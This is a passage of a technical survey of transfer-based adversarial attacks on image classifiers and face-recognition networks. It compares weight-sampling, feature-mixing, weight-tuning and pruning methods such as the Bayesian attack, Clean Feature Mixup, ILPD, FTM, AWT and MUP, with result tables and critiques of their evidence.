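LGV draws on a fixed set of 40 networks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a different team from the one behind ghost networks, instead sample new weights from a continuous distribution at every step. Their attack maximises the average loss over M samples:

maximise (1/M)·Σ L(x + d, y; w_j), with each w_j drawn from p(w | D)

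Here p(w | D) approximates the posterior given the training data D. The simplest version is an isotropic Gaussian, N(ŵ, σ²I), which adds independent noise of the same variance to every weight of a network ŵ. Li and colleagues choose it because the attacker does not know how the target differs from the surrogate and so has no reason to favour any direction.

Without further training, this is the random-noise attack that Gubri and colleagues had tested. Li and colleagues add a fine-tuning stage that makes the surrogate work well under such noise. Ideally, it would minimise the average training loss over many noisy copies:

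minimise over ŵ: E_e[ L(ŵ + e) ], with e drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Computing this average for every batch would be slow, so they replace it with the worst noise in a region of likely values. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights, then to first order the worst noise points along g:

e* = λ·g/‖g‖

The constant λ sets the size of e*. Substituting e* into the first-order expansion of the loss gives L(ŵ) + λ‖g‖, so the fine-tuning penalises weights at which a small step would raise the loss quickly. Li and colleagues estimate the penalty's gradient, which involves the Hessian, by computing the loss gradient at ŵ and at a point a small distance along e*, then dividing the difference by that distance.

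The second version learns the shape of the distribution from training. It uses SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, developed to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. SWAG records the weights as training proceeds and fits a Gaussian to them. The mean is the average of the recorded weights. As *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) sets out, the simplest version gives each weight its own variance:

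variance of a weight = average of its squared values − square of its average value

Weights that moved more in training therefore receive more noise. The full method adds a low-rank term, which makes groups of weights vary together. Li and colleagues combine SWAG with the isotropic noise by adding the two covariances.

The table shows what each part contributes. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with limits of 4/255 and 8/255.

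| Attack | CIFAR-10, average of six targets | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 43.1% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Isotropic noise, no fine-tuning | 57.4% | 66.7% | 31.0% |
| Isotropic noise, fine-tuning | 79.0% | 93.5% | 51.0% |
| SWAG, fine-tuning | 83.4% | 97.7% | 73.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the noise added 14 points and the fine-tuning added another 22. Fine-tuning also made the noisy copies more accurate on clean images, where the lowest accuracy among 100 samples rose from 90.6% to 91.9%.

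Li and colleagues dropped SWAG's low-rank term after finding that it made little difference. Without that term, SWAG records how far each weight moved in training but not how the weights moved together. If losing that information hardly affects transfer, the amount of movement may matter more in LGV than the particular subspace. The comparison is only suggestive, because LGV uses different fine-tuning.

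### The 19-point gain on ImageNet

The main ImageNet test used 5,000 images, 50 steps and ten convolutional targets other than ResNet-50. The full Bayesian attack averaged a 91.3% success rate, compared with 72.3% for LGV and 27.7% for the plain attack. Li and colleagues report the lead over LGV as a gain of about 19 points over the previous best method. On CIFAR-10, the lead over LGV was only four points.

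Some of the gap may come from the number of networks each method attacks per step, which is normally one for LGV. In a later test, the same team gave LGV five networks per step, used new images and took the target networks from another collection. The Bayesian attack's average lead over LGV on the four architectures common to both tests fell from 16 points to 11, though the new images and target networks could also have affected the result. Wang and colleagues ranked the Bayesian attack first among ensemble methods in their 2026 benchmark.

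Li and colleagues also compared their attack with a conventional ensemble of ResNet-50, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. Over seven targets, the ensemble averaged 46.6%, while samples from one fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 92.2%. This suggests that realism is not what matters most, since separately trained networks with different architectures are surely more realistic stand-ins for an unseen target than noisy copies of one network. However, the ensemble's members had no special fine-tuning, so the test does not show how useful architectural variety would be among equally good surrogates.

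The attack was much weaker against targets unlike the surrogate. It fooled the vision transformer ViT-B on 21.7% of images, about twice LGV's rate. It fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 11.0%, compared with 9.3% for the plain attack.

### Randomising the image as well

The same team extended the method in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023). At each step, the attacker now samples both weights and small random changes to the image:

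maximise (1/MS)·Σ_j Σ_k L(x + d + u_k, y; w_j)

where u_k is the random change to the image. Li and colleagues reason that different targets may preprocess the same picture differently. They draw five sets of weights and five image changes per step, so each step needs 25 gradients instead of one.

They tested it on a harder set of ten targets that included four vision transformers. Without fine-tuning, the plain attack had an average success rate of 20.5%, compared with about 28% for weight noise alone and 45.1% for weight and image noise together. Fitting the image noise to the perturbations that the attack produces as it runs raised this to 56.4%, about the same as the 56.1% that the original Bayesian attack achieved with fine-tuning.

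The extended fine-tuning keeps the loss low under the worst small changes to both the weights and the training images. It raised the average to 75.2%. The gains were largest on transformers, with success on ViT-B rising from 24.0% to 58.2%.

Li and colleagues separately varied the strength of the two parts of the fine-tuning, which shows where the improvement comes from. In every row below, the attacker still samples random weights and images during the attack.

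| Fine-tuning protects against | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Changes to the weights | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| Changes to the image | 74.3% | 14.1% |
| Both | 75.2% | 13.3% |
| Much larger changes to the image | 47.4% | 22.7% |

When fine-tuning already protects against changes to the image, also protecting against changes to the weights adds less than one point on ordinary targets. Li and colleagues note that the image part resembles adversarial training. Robust surrogates transfer unusually well, so much of the improvement probably comes from a more robust surrogate rather than a more realistic set of variants. The last row fits this explanation, since stronger protection made the surrogate better against adversarially trained targets and worse against ordinary ones.

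### Starting from random weights in face recognition

Methods that fine-tune a trained network all explore weights near one starting point. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) adds a second starting point. A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are close. The attacker alters one person's photograph so that its embedding moves closer to that of another person's photograph.

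Diverse Parameters Augmentation trains one copy of the surrogate from its published weights and another from random weights. Both need a new output layer, because developers often release a face-recognition network without the one used in training. The attacker saves networks at intervals during both runs and attacks them all together. From the second attack step, the method also nudges each network's features in the direction that makes the attack harder, so the attacker has to find an image that works despite the change.

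Zhou and colleagues tested it on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection, using a small network called MobileFace as the surrogate. The attack took 200 steps and could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels.

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original surrogate | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| Original network and the last network from each run | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% |
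| Networks saved throughout both runs | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| The same networks with resistance in the features | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Using networks saved throughout training, rather than only the last ones, doubled success on FaceNet. Zhou and colleagues say the random starting point made the set more diverse, but these tests do not isolate its effect, because every row after the first includes networks from both runs.

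LGV did surprisingly badly in their comparison, with 4.8% on IR152, 19.6% on IRSE50 and 15.7% on FaceNet. The original surrogate reached 73.4% on IRSE50. Zhou and colleagues blame LGV's use of one random network per step and its single starting point. Neither seems enough to explain such a large loss, because LGV had the same two features when it tripled success on ImageNet. Another possible cause is the missing output layer. LGV has to train a new one from random values at a high learning rate, which could damage the rest of the network.

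## Mixing clean features into the attack, 2023

Feature mixing does not need the training images or extra training that the best weight-sampling attacks require before they can start. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) presents Clean Feature Mixup (CFM), a method designed for targeted attacks. CFM uses an ordinary trained network and mixes the features of clean images into those of the attacked image while the attack runs. Two other methods from the same year, DHF and ILPD, also mix in clean features but use less randomness, so comparing them with CFM helps show how much of the gain depends on random variation.

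### How Clean Feature Mixup works

CFM attacks a batch of images together, 20 at a time in the main tests. It works as follows:

1. Add a mixing module after every fully connected layer and after the deeper convolutional layers.
2. Run the clean images through the network once and store the features that reach each module.
3. At each attack step, run the attacked images through the network. Each module switches on with probability p. If it does, it shuffles the stored features among the images in the batch and mixes them into the current features.
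4. Compute the gradient through the mixed network and take the usual signed step.

For image i, an active module computes

f′(i) = (1 − α(i)) · f(i) + α(i) · c(s(i))

where f(i) is the attacked image's features and c(s(i)) is the stored clean features of whichever image the shuffle assigned to it. The mixing ratio α(i) has one entry per channel, the grid of values that one filter of a convolutional layer produces. Each entry is a random number between 0 and 0.75, so a channel always keeps at least a quarter of its attacked value.

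Because the stored features stay constant throughout the attack, mixing them in has the same effect as multiplying a channel's weights by 1 − α and adding a fixed amount to its output. Each pass in effect runs a slightly different network, although the trained weights never change. In the expected loss over variants, v now specifies which layers mix features, in what ratios, and which stored features they use.

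### Where and how often to mix

A convolutional layer gets a module only if its output has at most a sixteenth of the picture's spatial size, typically after two pooling layers. Earlier layers respond to fine detail at exact positions, so their features vary a lot as the attack randomly resizes the picture at every step. Mixing in features stored from the original picture would disturb the network too much at these layers.

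The probability p limits how many layers mix at once. Byun and colleagues set it to 0.1 on ImageNet, so in a network with 40 modules, an average of four would mix on each pass. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) add optimised disturbances to the random ones in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*. They found that the surrogate classifies only 3.8% of clean images correctly when every eligible layer mixes in clean features.

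On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues raised p to 0.25, explaining only that CFM needs more mixing because the dataset has just ten classes. The number of classes may matter because a shuffled image belongs to the same class as the attacked one about a tenth of the time, and then it adds no rival class.

*Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* shows how p interacts with the largest mixing ratio, α_max. The table gives average targeted success on ten difficult targets, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

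| p | α_max = 0.5 | α_max = 0.75 | α_max = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 57.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.10 | 58.0% | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.5% | 58.9% | 50.3% |

The product of p and α_max roughly measures total mixing. Success is lowest where the product is smallest (0.025) or largest (0.15), and the two best results both have a product of 0.075. Heavy mixing at a few layers therefore seems to work about as well as lighter mixing at more layers. Ghost networks showed a similar pattern, since ResNets of different depths tolerated about the same total erosion.

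### A one-channel example

Suppose that a channel has the value 0 for the clean image and that the attack has raised it to 4, because a high value supports the target class. Another image in the batch has a clean value of −2. With α = 0.5, the two kinds of mixing give

own clean features: 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 0 = 2

another image's clean features: 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · (−2) = 1

The image's own features cancel half of the attack's change and move the prediction back towards the true label. The other image's features also cancel half of the change, but they lower the channel by a further 1, towards a picture of something else.

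Byun and colleagues describe these effects as two competitors to the attack. The image's own features act like a friendly perturbation towards the correct class, and another image's features act like an attack towards a different class. Without mixing, an attack can succeed by strongly disturbing a few of the surrogate's features, which the target may not use. With competitors present, those few may not be enough, so the attack has to disturb a wider range of features. Byun and colleagues argue that this makes the adversarial image more likely to fool other networks.

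Mixing also changes the gradient. When the attacked value rises by 1, the mixed value rises by 0.5, whichever clean value is mixed in, so the gradient passing back through the channel is halved. In general, it is multiplied by 1 − α. Since each channel has its own ratio, each step relies less on the heavily mixed channels, which change from step to step. The later layers also receive 2 or 1 instead of 4, and because they are nonlinear, they pass back a different gradient.

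Most of a ResNet's convolutional layers lie on the residual branches, so CFM slightly favours the skip connections, as the Skip Gradient Method does on purpose. The effect is probably too small to matter much. With p = 0.1 and an average ratio of 0.375, mixing reduces the gradient through a branch of three convolutional layers by about 11% on average, far less than the Skip Gradient Method.

### Results on targeted attacks

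Byun and colleagues tested CFM on 1,000 images with a limit of 16/255 and 300 steps. CFM used one of those steps to store the clean features. All the main attacks used momentum, blurred the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, and varied the image at random, usually by resizing it. They raised the target class's logit directly instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss, because the gradient of that loss shrinks once the surrogate confidently predicts the target class.

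The published averages cover ten convolutional networks, including the surrogate itself. The last column leaves the surrogate out.

| Surrogate | Attack | Average of ten | Average without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Without CFM | 49.4% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | With CFM | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Inception v3 | Without CFM | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Inception v3 | With CFM | 39.2% | 32.9% |

Excluding the surrogate from the average matters most when the surrogate is Inception v3. Without CFM, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images against Inception v3 but rarely against the other nine networks. CFM lowered success on Inception v3 to 95.9% and raised the average on the other nine almost sevenfold.

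CFM adds little computation. With ResNet-50 as the source model, each image took 3.72 seconds with CFM and 3.29 seconds without it. The next-best method in the main comparison, which paints the picture onto random 3D objects, took 9.05 seconds and had an average success rate of 69.2% on the ten networks. Admix, which mixes whole images, averaged 58.0% in the simplified version that Byun and colleagues used for most tests. Its original version averaged 67.2% but took 49 seconds per image.

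CFM depends heavily on random resizing when the surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50. On ten harder targets, the attack with neither technique had an average success rate of 0.6%. CFM alone raised this to 9.3%, resizing alone to 17.5%, and both together to 42.8%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM alone reached 47.1%, compared with 41.0% for resizing alone. Byun and colleagues warn that an attack easily overfits when the image size never changes, and the adversarially trained surrogate seems less prone to this.

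Some vision transformers remained difficult to attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM raised the success rate on ViT only from 0.7% to 4.3%, but on LeViT, a transformer that borrows from convolutional designs, it raised the rate from 13.1% to 46.1%. For ViT, changing the surrogate helped more than adding CFM did. With the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time without CFM and 29.5% with it.

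The largest gains came against defences on CIFAR-10. One defence, DVERGE, trains three small ResNets to rely on different features, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, CFM raised the success rate against DVERGE from 14.9% to 59.3%. The gain was similar with DenseNet-121 (9.9% to 45.1%) but small with Inception v3 (5.0% to 8.3%). With Inception v3, a method that averages gradients from around the current image also had a higher mean success rate than CFM over nine CIFAR-10 targets (48.0% compared with 41.7%), but it took five times as long.

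### Testing the competition explanation

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that CFM was the most effective of the targeted attacks in its category, but that result does not show that competition makes it effective. Byun and colleagues' ablation gives better evidence because it changes one part of CFM at a time. The table combines its results with two baselines from the appendix. All the attacks start from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, use random resizing and are tested on the same ten difficult targets.

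| What the attack mixes in | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0% |
| Other images, before the network (Admix) | 45.5% |
| The image's own clean features | 55.7% |
| Features of other images under attack | 59.2% |
| Shuffled clean features (full CFM) | 61.9% |

The main text of the paper gives 37.0% for Admix, but the ten individual results in the appendix average 45.5%. Both are well below CFM's figure. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of mixing inside the network, because the two methods also mix differently. Admix adds a fifth of another image's pixel values, whereas CFM replaces up to three quarters of a channel at a few layers.

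CFM improves on the attack without mixing by 20.9 points. Mixing in the image's own clean features accounts for 14.7 of those points, so most of the gain does not depend on features from another class. Shuffling mixes in features from other images and adds the remaining 6.2 points, which supports the idea that features from different images provide useful interference.

The result for images under attack fits the explanation less well. Each of those images is moving towards its own target class, so its features contain the kind of rival attack that CFM imitates with clean features. If rival attacks mattered most, these features should have worked at least as well as clean ones, but they scored 2.7 points lower. Byun and colleagues conclude that clean features are important, but the difference is small, so features from images under attack still provide most of the benefit.

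How often an image is mixed with its own features rather than another image's hardly matters either. The shuffle gives an image its own features one time in five in a batch of five, compared with one time in thirty in a batch of thirty. The success rate stayed between 61.0% and 61.9% for all four batch sizes that Byun and colleagues tried. Using one random ratio for all channels, instead of one per channel, gave 61.0%, a loss no larger than the variation between batch sizes.

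Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, used singular value decomposition to split the clean features into components and removed the strongest one, which earlier research had found to contribute most to a network's prediction. If competition between classes drives CFM, removing this component should weaken the attack.

Removing the most class-specific part of the clean features slightly strengthened the attack. The average success rate across ten models rose from 74.6% to 75.4% for ResNet-50 and from 39.2% to 40.9% for Inception v3, and success against DVERGE rose from 59.3% to 69.9%. Weng and colleagues also stopped mixing at the fully connected layers, so either change could have contributed. Even so, clean features seem to be useful without their most class-specific part.

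These results leave open a simpler explanation, that an attack transfers better when it has to succeed with part of its effect cancelled. The ablation cannot confirm this because it has no version that scales the attacked features by 1 − α and adds either nothing or only random noise. The other two 2023 methods come closer to testing this because they mix in only the attacked image's own features.

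### Diversifying the High-level Features

In *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that large networks have more features than they need. When they masked half the features in the last sixth of ResNet-101's layers, the network still classified 60.0% of images correctly. They reasoned that an attacker can disturb these redundant features without spoiling the surrogate, and that the attack would then focus on features that different networks share.

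Their method, DHF, makes two changes at each chosen layer. It first mixes in the clean features of the same image:

y* = (1 − η) · y_adv + η · y_clean, with η drawn uniformly from [0, 0.2]

DHF then picks 10% of the resulting values at random and replaces them with the mean of the features. It does this on every pass at the last five sixths of the layers, so the features it treats as "high-level" come from most of the network.

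With η = 0.1, the attacked value of 4 in the earlier example becomes 3.6. This is a much milder change than CFM makes to a channel, but it compounds from layer to layer. If the layers were linear and had no shortcuts, mixing at ten layers in a row with an average η of 0.1 would leave about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the attack's change.

Wang and colleagues tested DHF on untargeted attacks with momentum, using three surrogates and nine targets. At 16/255, the average success rate was 45.2% with unmodified surrogates, 57.7% with ghost networks and 61.1% with DHF. DHF's lead over ghost networks was larger at 8/255, with averages of 37.0% and 29.7%. Across different settings, success was low without mixing and peaked when the upper limit on η was 0.2. Replacing values with the mean raised success only slightly, and replacing more than 10% of them reduced it, so most of DHF's gain probably comes from the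 clean features.

The difference was largest against eight defences, with random resizing and padding added to every attack. DHF averaged 56.2%, the unmodified surrogates 43.1% and ghost networks 33.5%. The result for ghost networks is surprising because Li and colleagues had found that they helped against defences. However, Li and colleagues attacked several networks together, while Wang and colleagues attacked one at a time.

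### Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay

The team behind the Bayesian attack went further and removed nearly all the randomness. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, split the surrogate at one layer into a first part h, which computes the features, and a second part g, which classifies them. Their method, ILPD, then solves

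maximise L( g( h(x) + (1/γ) · (h(x + d) − h(x)) ), y ), with no pixel of d larger than ε

The difference h(x + d) − h(x) is the change that the attack causes in the features. ILPD divides it by a fixed number γ before passing it on, so the attack has to succeed with only a fraction of its effect. Rearranging the input to g gives

(1/γ) · h(x + d) + (1 − 1/γ) · h(x)

which is feature mixing with the image's own clean features and a constant ratio of 1 − 1/γ. On ImageNet the best setting tested was γ = 10, where clean features make up 90% of the mixture. The attacked value of 4 becomes 0.4.

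The idea came from a problem with older attacks on intermediate features, which first run an ordinary attack to find a harmful direction in feature space and then push the features as far as possible along it. Li and colleagues found that the second stage drifts away from the chosen direction, which lowers the loss on both the surrogate and the target. ILPD needs only one stage. If a tenth of the feature change is enough to fool g, the adversarial image itself produces a change ten times as large in the same direction.

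They tested it on untargeted attacks from ResNet-50, with 5,000 images, 100 steps and a limit of 8/255.

| Target | Plain iterative attack | ILPD |
|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 84.0% |
| Inception v3 | 22.1% | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 9.7% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B | 4.4% | 20.4% |
| Average of 13 targets | 22.4% | 57.1% |

The best competing method averaged 47.0%. Adding random resizing to ILPD raised ILPD's average to 63.2%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the average rose from 48.6% to 62.8%. On four robust ImageNet networks, the average rose from 10.6% to 24.7%, mostly because of EfficientNet and Inception v3. Success on a robust ResNet-50 increased by only two points.

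ILPD works at almost any depth. Splitting ResNet-50 at any of the first eleven positions gave an average above 53%, including 53.1% at the first. CFM avoids early layers, but ILPD can use them because its main attack does not resize the image, so the clean and attacked features always line up.

### Which parts are random

| | CFM | DHF | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that mix | Random, 10% of eligible layers on average on ImageNet | Fixed, the last five sixths | Fixed, one layer |
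| Source of clean features | Random image in the batch | The same image | The same image |
| Share of clean features | Random, 0% to 75% per channel | Random, 0% to 20% | Fixed, 50% to 90% |
| Other randomness | None in the mixing itself | Which 10% of values to replace with the mean | Weak noise on the clean image |
| Tests | Targeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 and 16/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 |

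The noise in ILPD has a standard deviation of 0.05, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues added it only for a fair comparison with two competing methods that also randomise the clean image. Apart from this noise, ILPD attacks the same modified network at every step, and it still raised the average success rate on ImageNet by 35 points. Feature mixing can therefore improve transfer with very little variation between steps. However, random shuffling clearly helped in CFM's ablation, and targeted attacks may need more variety.

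### Keeping the surrogate less thoroughly fooled

Li and colleagues explain ILPD by comparing the gradients of surrogates and targets. In ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they found that the two gradients pointed in increasingly different directions after the first few steps of an ordinary attack. The attack optimises the image on the surrogate, so it soon fools the surrogate much more thoroughly than the target. Following the surrogate's gradient then makes a badly wrong prediction worse, which may help little against a target that is still mostly right.

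They traced the difference to two parts of the gradient calculation. One is its starting point, p − y, the gap between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The other is the pattern of active units in the later layers, which matters because a unit that outputs zero blocks the gradient. Replacing either with the target's values improved transfer markedly. A real attacker cannot do this, but ILPD has a similar effect because it gives the later layers milder features, which keeps the predicted probabilities and active units closer to the target's.

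ILPD made the gradients more alike, especially after the first 20 steps, but raised success by only four points in this test. The direct evidence for the explanation therefore comes from a setting where ILPD helped far less than it did on ImageNet.

If the explanation is right, a mixed surrogate resembles the target mainly in how far the attack has succeeded on it, and need not imitate the target's weights or architecture. This could also account for much of CFM's gain, since mixing in an image's own clean features weakens the attack's effect in the same way. But it does not explain why clean features from other images work even better.

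## Optimised perturbations and random pruning, 2023 to 2026

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) uses randomly chosen clean features to weaken an attack's effect. If having to overcome resistance makes an attack transfer better, it might help to calculate which change to the surrogate would most hinder the current adversarial image, rather than choose one at random. Feature Tuning Mixup and Adversarial Weight Tuning, both from 2024, calculate such changes to the surrogate's features and weights respectively. Other methods instead remove weights from the surrogate during the attack, and the most successful of these, RaPA, picks the weights at random.

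### Feature Tuning Mixup

Liang and colleagues argue that CFM misses an opportunity because its clean features have nothing to do with the attack in progress. Their method, Feature Tuning Mixup (FTM), keeps CFM's random mixing and adds a learned perturbation to the features at the same deep layers. The objective is

minimise over x_adv, maximise over Δz: L(F(x_adv; Δz), y_target)

where F(x_adv; Δz) is the surrogate with the perturbations Δz added to its features. The image changes to lower the loss on the target label, and the perturbations change to raise it.

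Finding the most harmful perturbations at every step would take many extra passes through the network. FTM makes do with one pass per step:

1. At each eligible layer, add the stored perturbation to the features z, giving z + β‖z‖ · Δz/‖Δz‖.
2. Select each of these layers with probability 0.1, and mix random clean features into the selected ones, as in CFM.
3. Run one forward and backward pass to get the gradient for the image and for the selected layers' perturbations.
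4. Update the image as usual, and add each selected layer's gradient to its stored perturbation. The other layers keep theirs.

The stored perturbation is a running sum of gradients, so it carries information from earlier steps, which Liang and colleagues compare to momentum. In a 300-step attack, each layer updates its perturbation about 30 times. They set β to 0.01, so the norm of the added perturbation is only 1% of the norm of the layer's own features. Attack success fell substantially once β exceeded 0.04. CFM, by contrast, can replace up to three quarters of a channel.

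Liang and colleagues also tested FTM-E, which attacks two copies of the surrogate together, each with its own perturbations. The averages below exclude the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Attack | Seconds per image | Nine convolutional targets | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CFM | 1.39 | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| ResNet-50 | FTM | 1.54 | 75.1% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 | FTM-E | 2.92 | 77.4% | 29.8% |
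| Inception v3 | CFM | 2.13 | 32.9% | 8.9% |
| Inception v3 | FTM | 2.35 | 36.7% | 11.5% |
| Inception v3 | FTM-E | 4.37 | 46.2% | 15.3% |

FTM gains three to five points over CFM and takes about 11% more time. FTM-E gains more but takes twice as long, and some of its advantage must come from averaging over two random mixtures instead of one. To check this, Liang and colleagues also attacked several CFM copies together. Two FTM copies beat five CFM copies, so the learned perturbations improve the attack beyond what a few more random draws can.

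FTM's optimised perturbations contribute less than its random mixing. Liang and colleagues call the clean features crucial to FTM's performance, and at its best setting the attack was weaker without them. FTM is therefore mostly CFM with a small optimised correction. Its results can show whether optimisation adds to random mixing, but not whether optimisation could replace it.

### Adversarial Weight Tuning

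Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, applied a similar idea to the weights, for untargeted attacks. Their method, AWT, needs no training data because it tunes the surrogate on the adversarial image under construction. Before each attack step, it computes

L_AWT(θ) = L(x_t, y; θ) + L(x, y; θ)

where θ is the surrogate's weights, x_t the current adversarial image, x the clean image and y the true label. It then updates the weights in two stages:

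θ̂ = θ + 0.005 · ∇L_AWT(θ)

θ ← θ − 0.002 · ∇L_AWT(θ̂)

The first stage moves the weights slightly in the worst direction, which steers the update towards a flatter region, as in the Bayesian attack's fine-tuning. The second stage makes the surrogate better at recognising the adversarial image, while the clean image's loss keeps the network stable.

The attacker then takes a step against the updated surrogate and restores the original weights before starting on the next image. AWT in effect runs brief adversarial training on each image, repeatedly updating the surrogate to resist the perturbation while the attack searches for changes that still work.

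#### The claim about surrogates and targets

Chen and colleagues justify AWT with a theoretical claim that some local perturbation can close the gap between surrogate and target. They simplify the problem by assuming that the target shares the surrogate's architecture and training data, so that it is the surrogate with its weights shifted by some amount η. Their first proposition states that if η is small enough, there is a change δ to the image for which

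‖f(x; θ + η) − f(x + δ; θ)‖ ≤ γ

with γ as small as one likes. The proof assumes that the network's output varies continuously with its weights, and that a change to the image alters the output by at most a fixed multiple of the change's size. A tiny η then moves the output by at most some small amount e. A suitably tiny δ also moves it by at most e, so the two outputs differ by at most 2e.

This proves only that two tiny changes both have tiny effects, not that one can imitate the other. If δ is zero, the same argument gives a bound of e instead of 2e, so leaving the image unchanged satisfies the proposition even better. The proof also covers only vanishingly small differences in weights, while separately trained networks can have very different weights, and it does not apply to different architectures.

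A second proposition holds that images with a large loss gradient with respect to the pixels also tend to have a large one with respect to the weights. Chen and colleagues use this to argue that flattening the loss in one space also flattens it in the other. They measured a correlation of 0.93, but this may mostly reflect how confident the network is about each image. Some correlation is expected because, by the chain rule, both gradients contain the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, which is small whenever the network is confidently right.

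#### How much the tuning helps

AWT's experiments are stronger than its theory. It takes its attack step from PGN and NCS, two earlier methods that average gradients at randomly sampled points around the image, so they are its natural baselines. The table gives average success rates on nine transformers, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps.

| Surrogate | PGN | NCS | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|
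| ResNet-50 | 52.9% | 52.8% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.9% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Inception v3 | 34.2% | 41.3% | 42.0% |

The gain over the better baseline shrinks from 9.4 points on ResNet-50 to 0.7 on Inception v3. Chen and colleagues used the same tuning rates throughout, so Inception v3 might need different ones.

They also added the weight tuning, without the sampling that AWT takes from PGN and NCS, to four attacks that transform the image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this raised the average success rate over nine targets of both kinds from 39.2% to 44.0% for random resizing and padding, from 45.2% to 54.4% for Admix, and from 35.3% to 51.1% for pixel scaling.

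Adjusting the weights requires two extra backward passes per step, which is few compared with the 40 gradients that the sampling already needs. But Chen and colleagues did not compare AWT with LGV, the Bayesian attack or any other method that varies the weights at random. Moving the weights by the same distance in a random direction at each step would show how much of the gain depends on calculating the direction.

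Chen and colleagues measured transferability by adding random noise to the surrogate's weights and averaging the change in its output on an adversarial image. A lower score should mean better transfer. Over 100 images, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with the effect on VGG-16. It was less reliable for comparing attacks. At the lowest noise level on ResNet-50, the plain momentum attack scored better than PGN (0.193 against 0.224), although PGN fools transformers more than three times as often. Chen and colleagues attribute this to too few noise samples. An image's resistance to small random weight changes may also be a poor guide to whether it will transfer to another network.

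### Removing the least important weights

A pruning attack can choose weights in the opposite way, by removing those that make the least difference. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, reasoned that trained networks contain many redundant weights and that an attack can overfit to them. Their method, MUP, gives each weight θ_i the score

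V_i = | θ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i |

MUP scores each weight with a first-order estimate of how much the loss on the current image would change if that weight were zero. One backward pass gives the scores for all the weights. MUP then masks the lowest-scoring 15% of weights in Inception v3, 25% in DenseNet-121 or 30% in Inception v4, and uses the remaining weights to compute the attack step. It recalculates the scores at every step, so the mask changes with the image.

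Yang and colleagues compared MUP with ghost networks in untargeted attacks at 16/255. They averaged the results over eight target models, six of them with defences. The TAIG-R attack averages gradients over noisy, darkened copies of the image.

| Surrogate | Attack | Unmodified surrogate | Ghost networks | MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Momentum | 23.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Inception v3 | Pixel scaling | 37.7% | 33.6% | 42.8% |
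| Inception v3 | TAIG-R | 55.6% | 50.9% | 60.5% |
| Inception v4 | Momentum | 23.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| Inception v4 | Pixel scaling | 45.6% | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Inception v4 | TAIG-R | 61.4% | 49.5% | 66.6% |

Ghost networks helped the plain momentum attack almost as much as MUP did, but they weakened both of the stronger attacks, whereas MUP helped all three. As with the Skip Gradient Method's γ, the best masking rate depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target.

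Yang and colleagues also tried removing the weights with the smallest absolute values, at the same rates, and found that this did not help. They conclude that the importance score must depend on the image. However, the size of a weight never changes during the attack, so this version removes the same weights at every step and attacks one fixed network. The test therefore removes both the importance score and the variation between steps, and cannot separate their effects, so these results do not clearly favour choosing weights carefully over choosing at random.

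Wang and colleagues developed Diversified Weight Pruning alongside their tests of ghost networks in targeted attacks. The method also removes only weights with small absolute values, but it makes the pruned networks differ from one another. Wang and colleagues report gains in targeted success of up to 10.1% on adversarially trained networks, 6.6% on non-convolutional ones and 7.0% on Google Cloud Vision, which suggests that the variation matters.

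### One scaled network in place of many pruned ones

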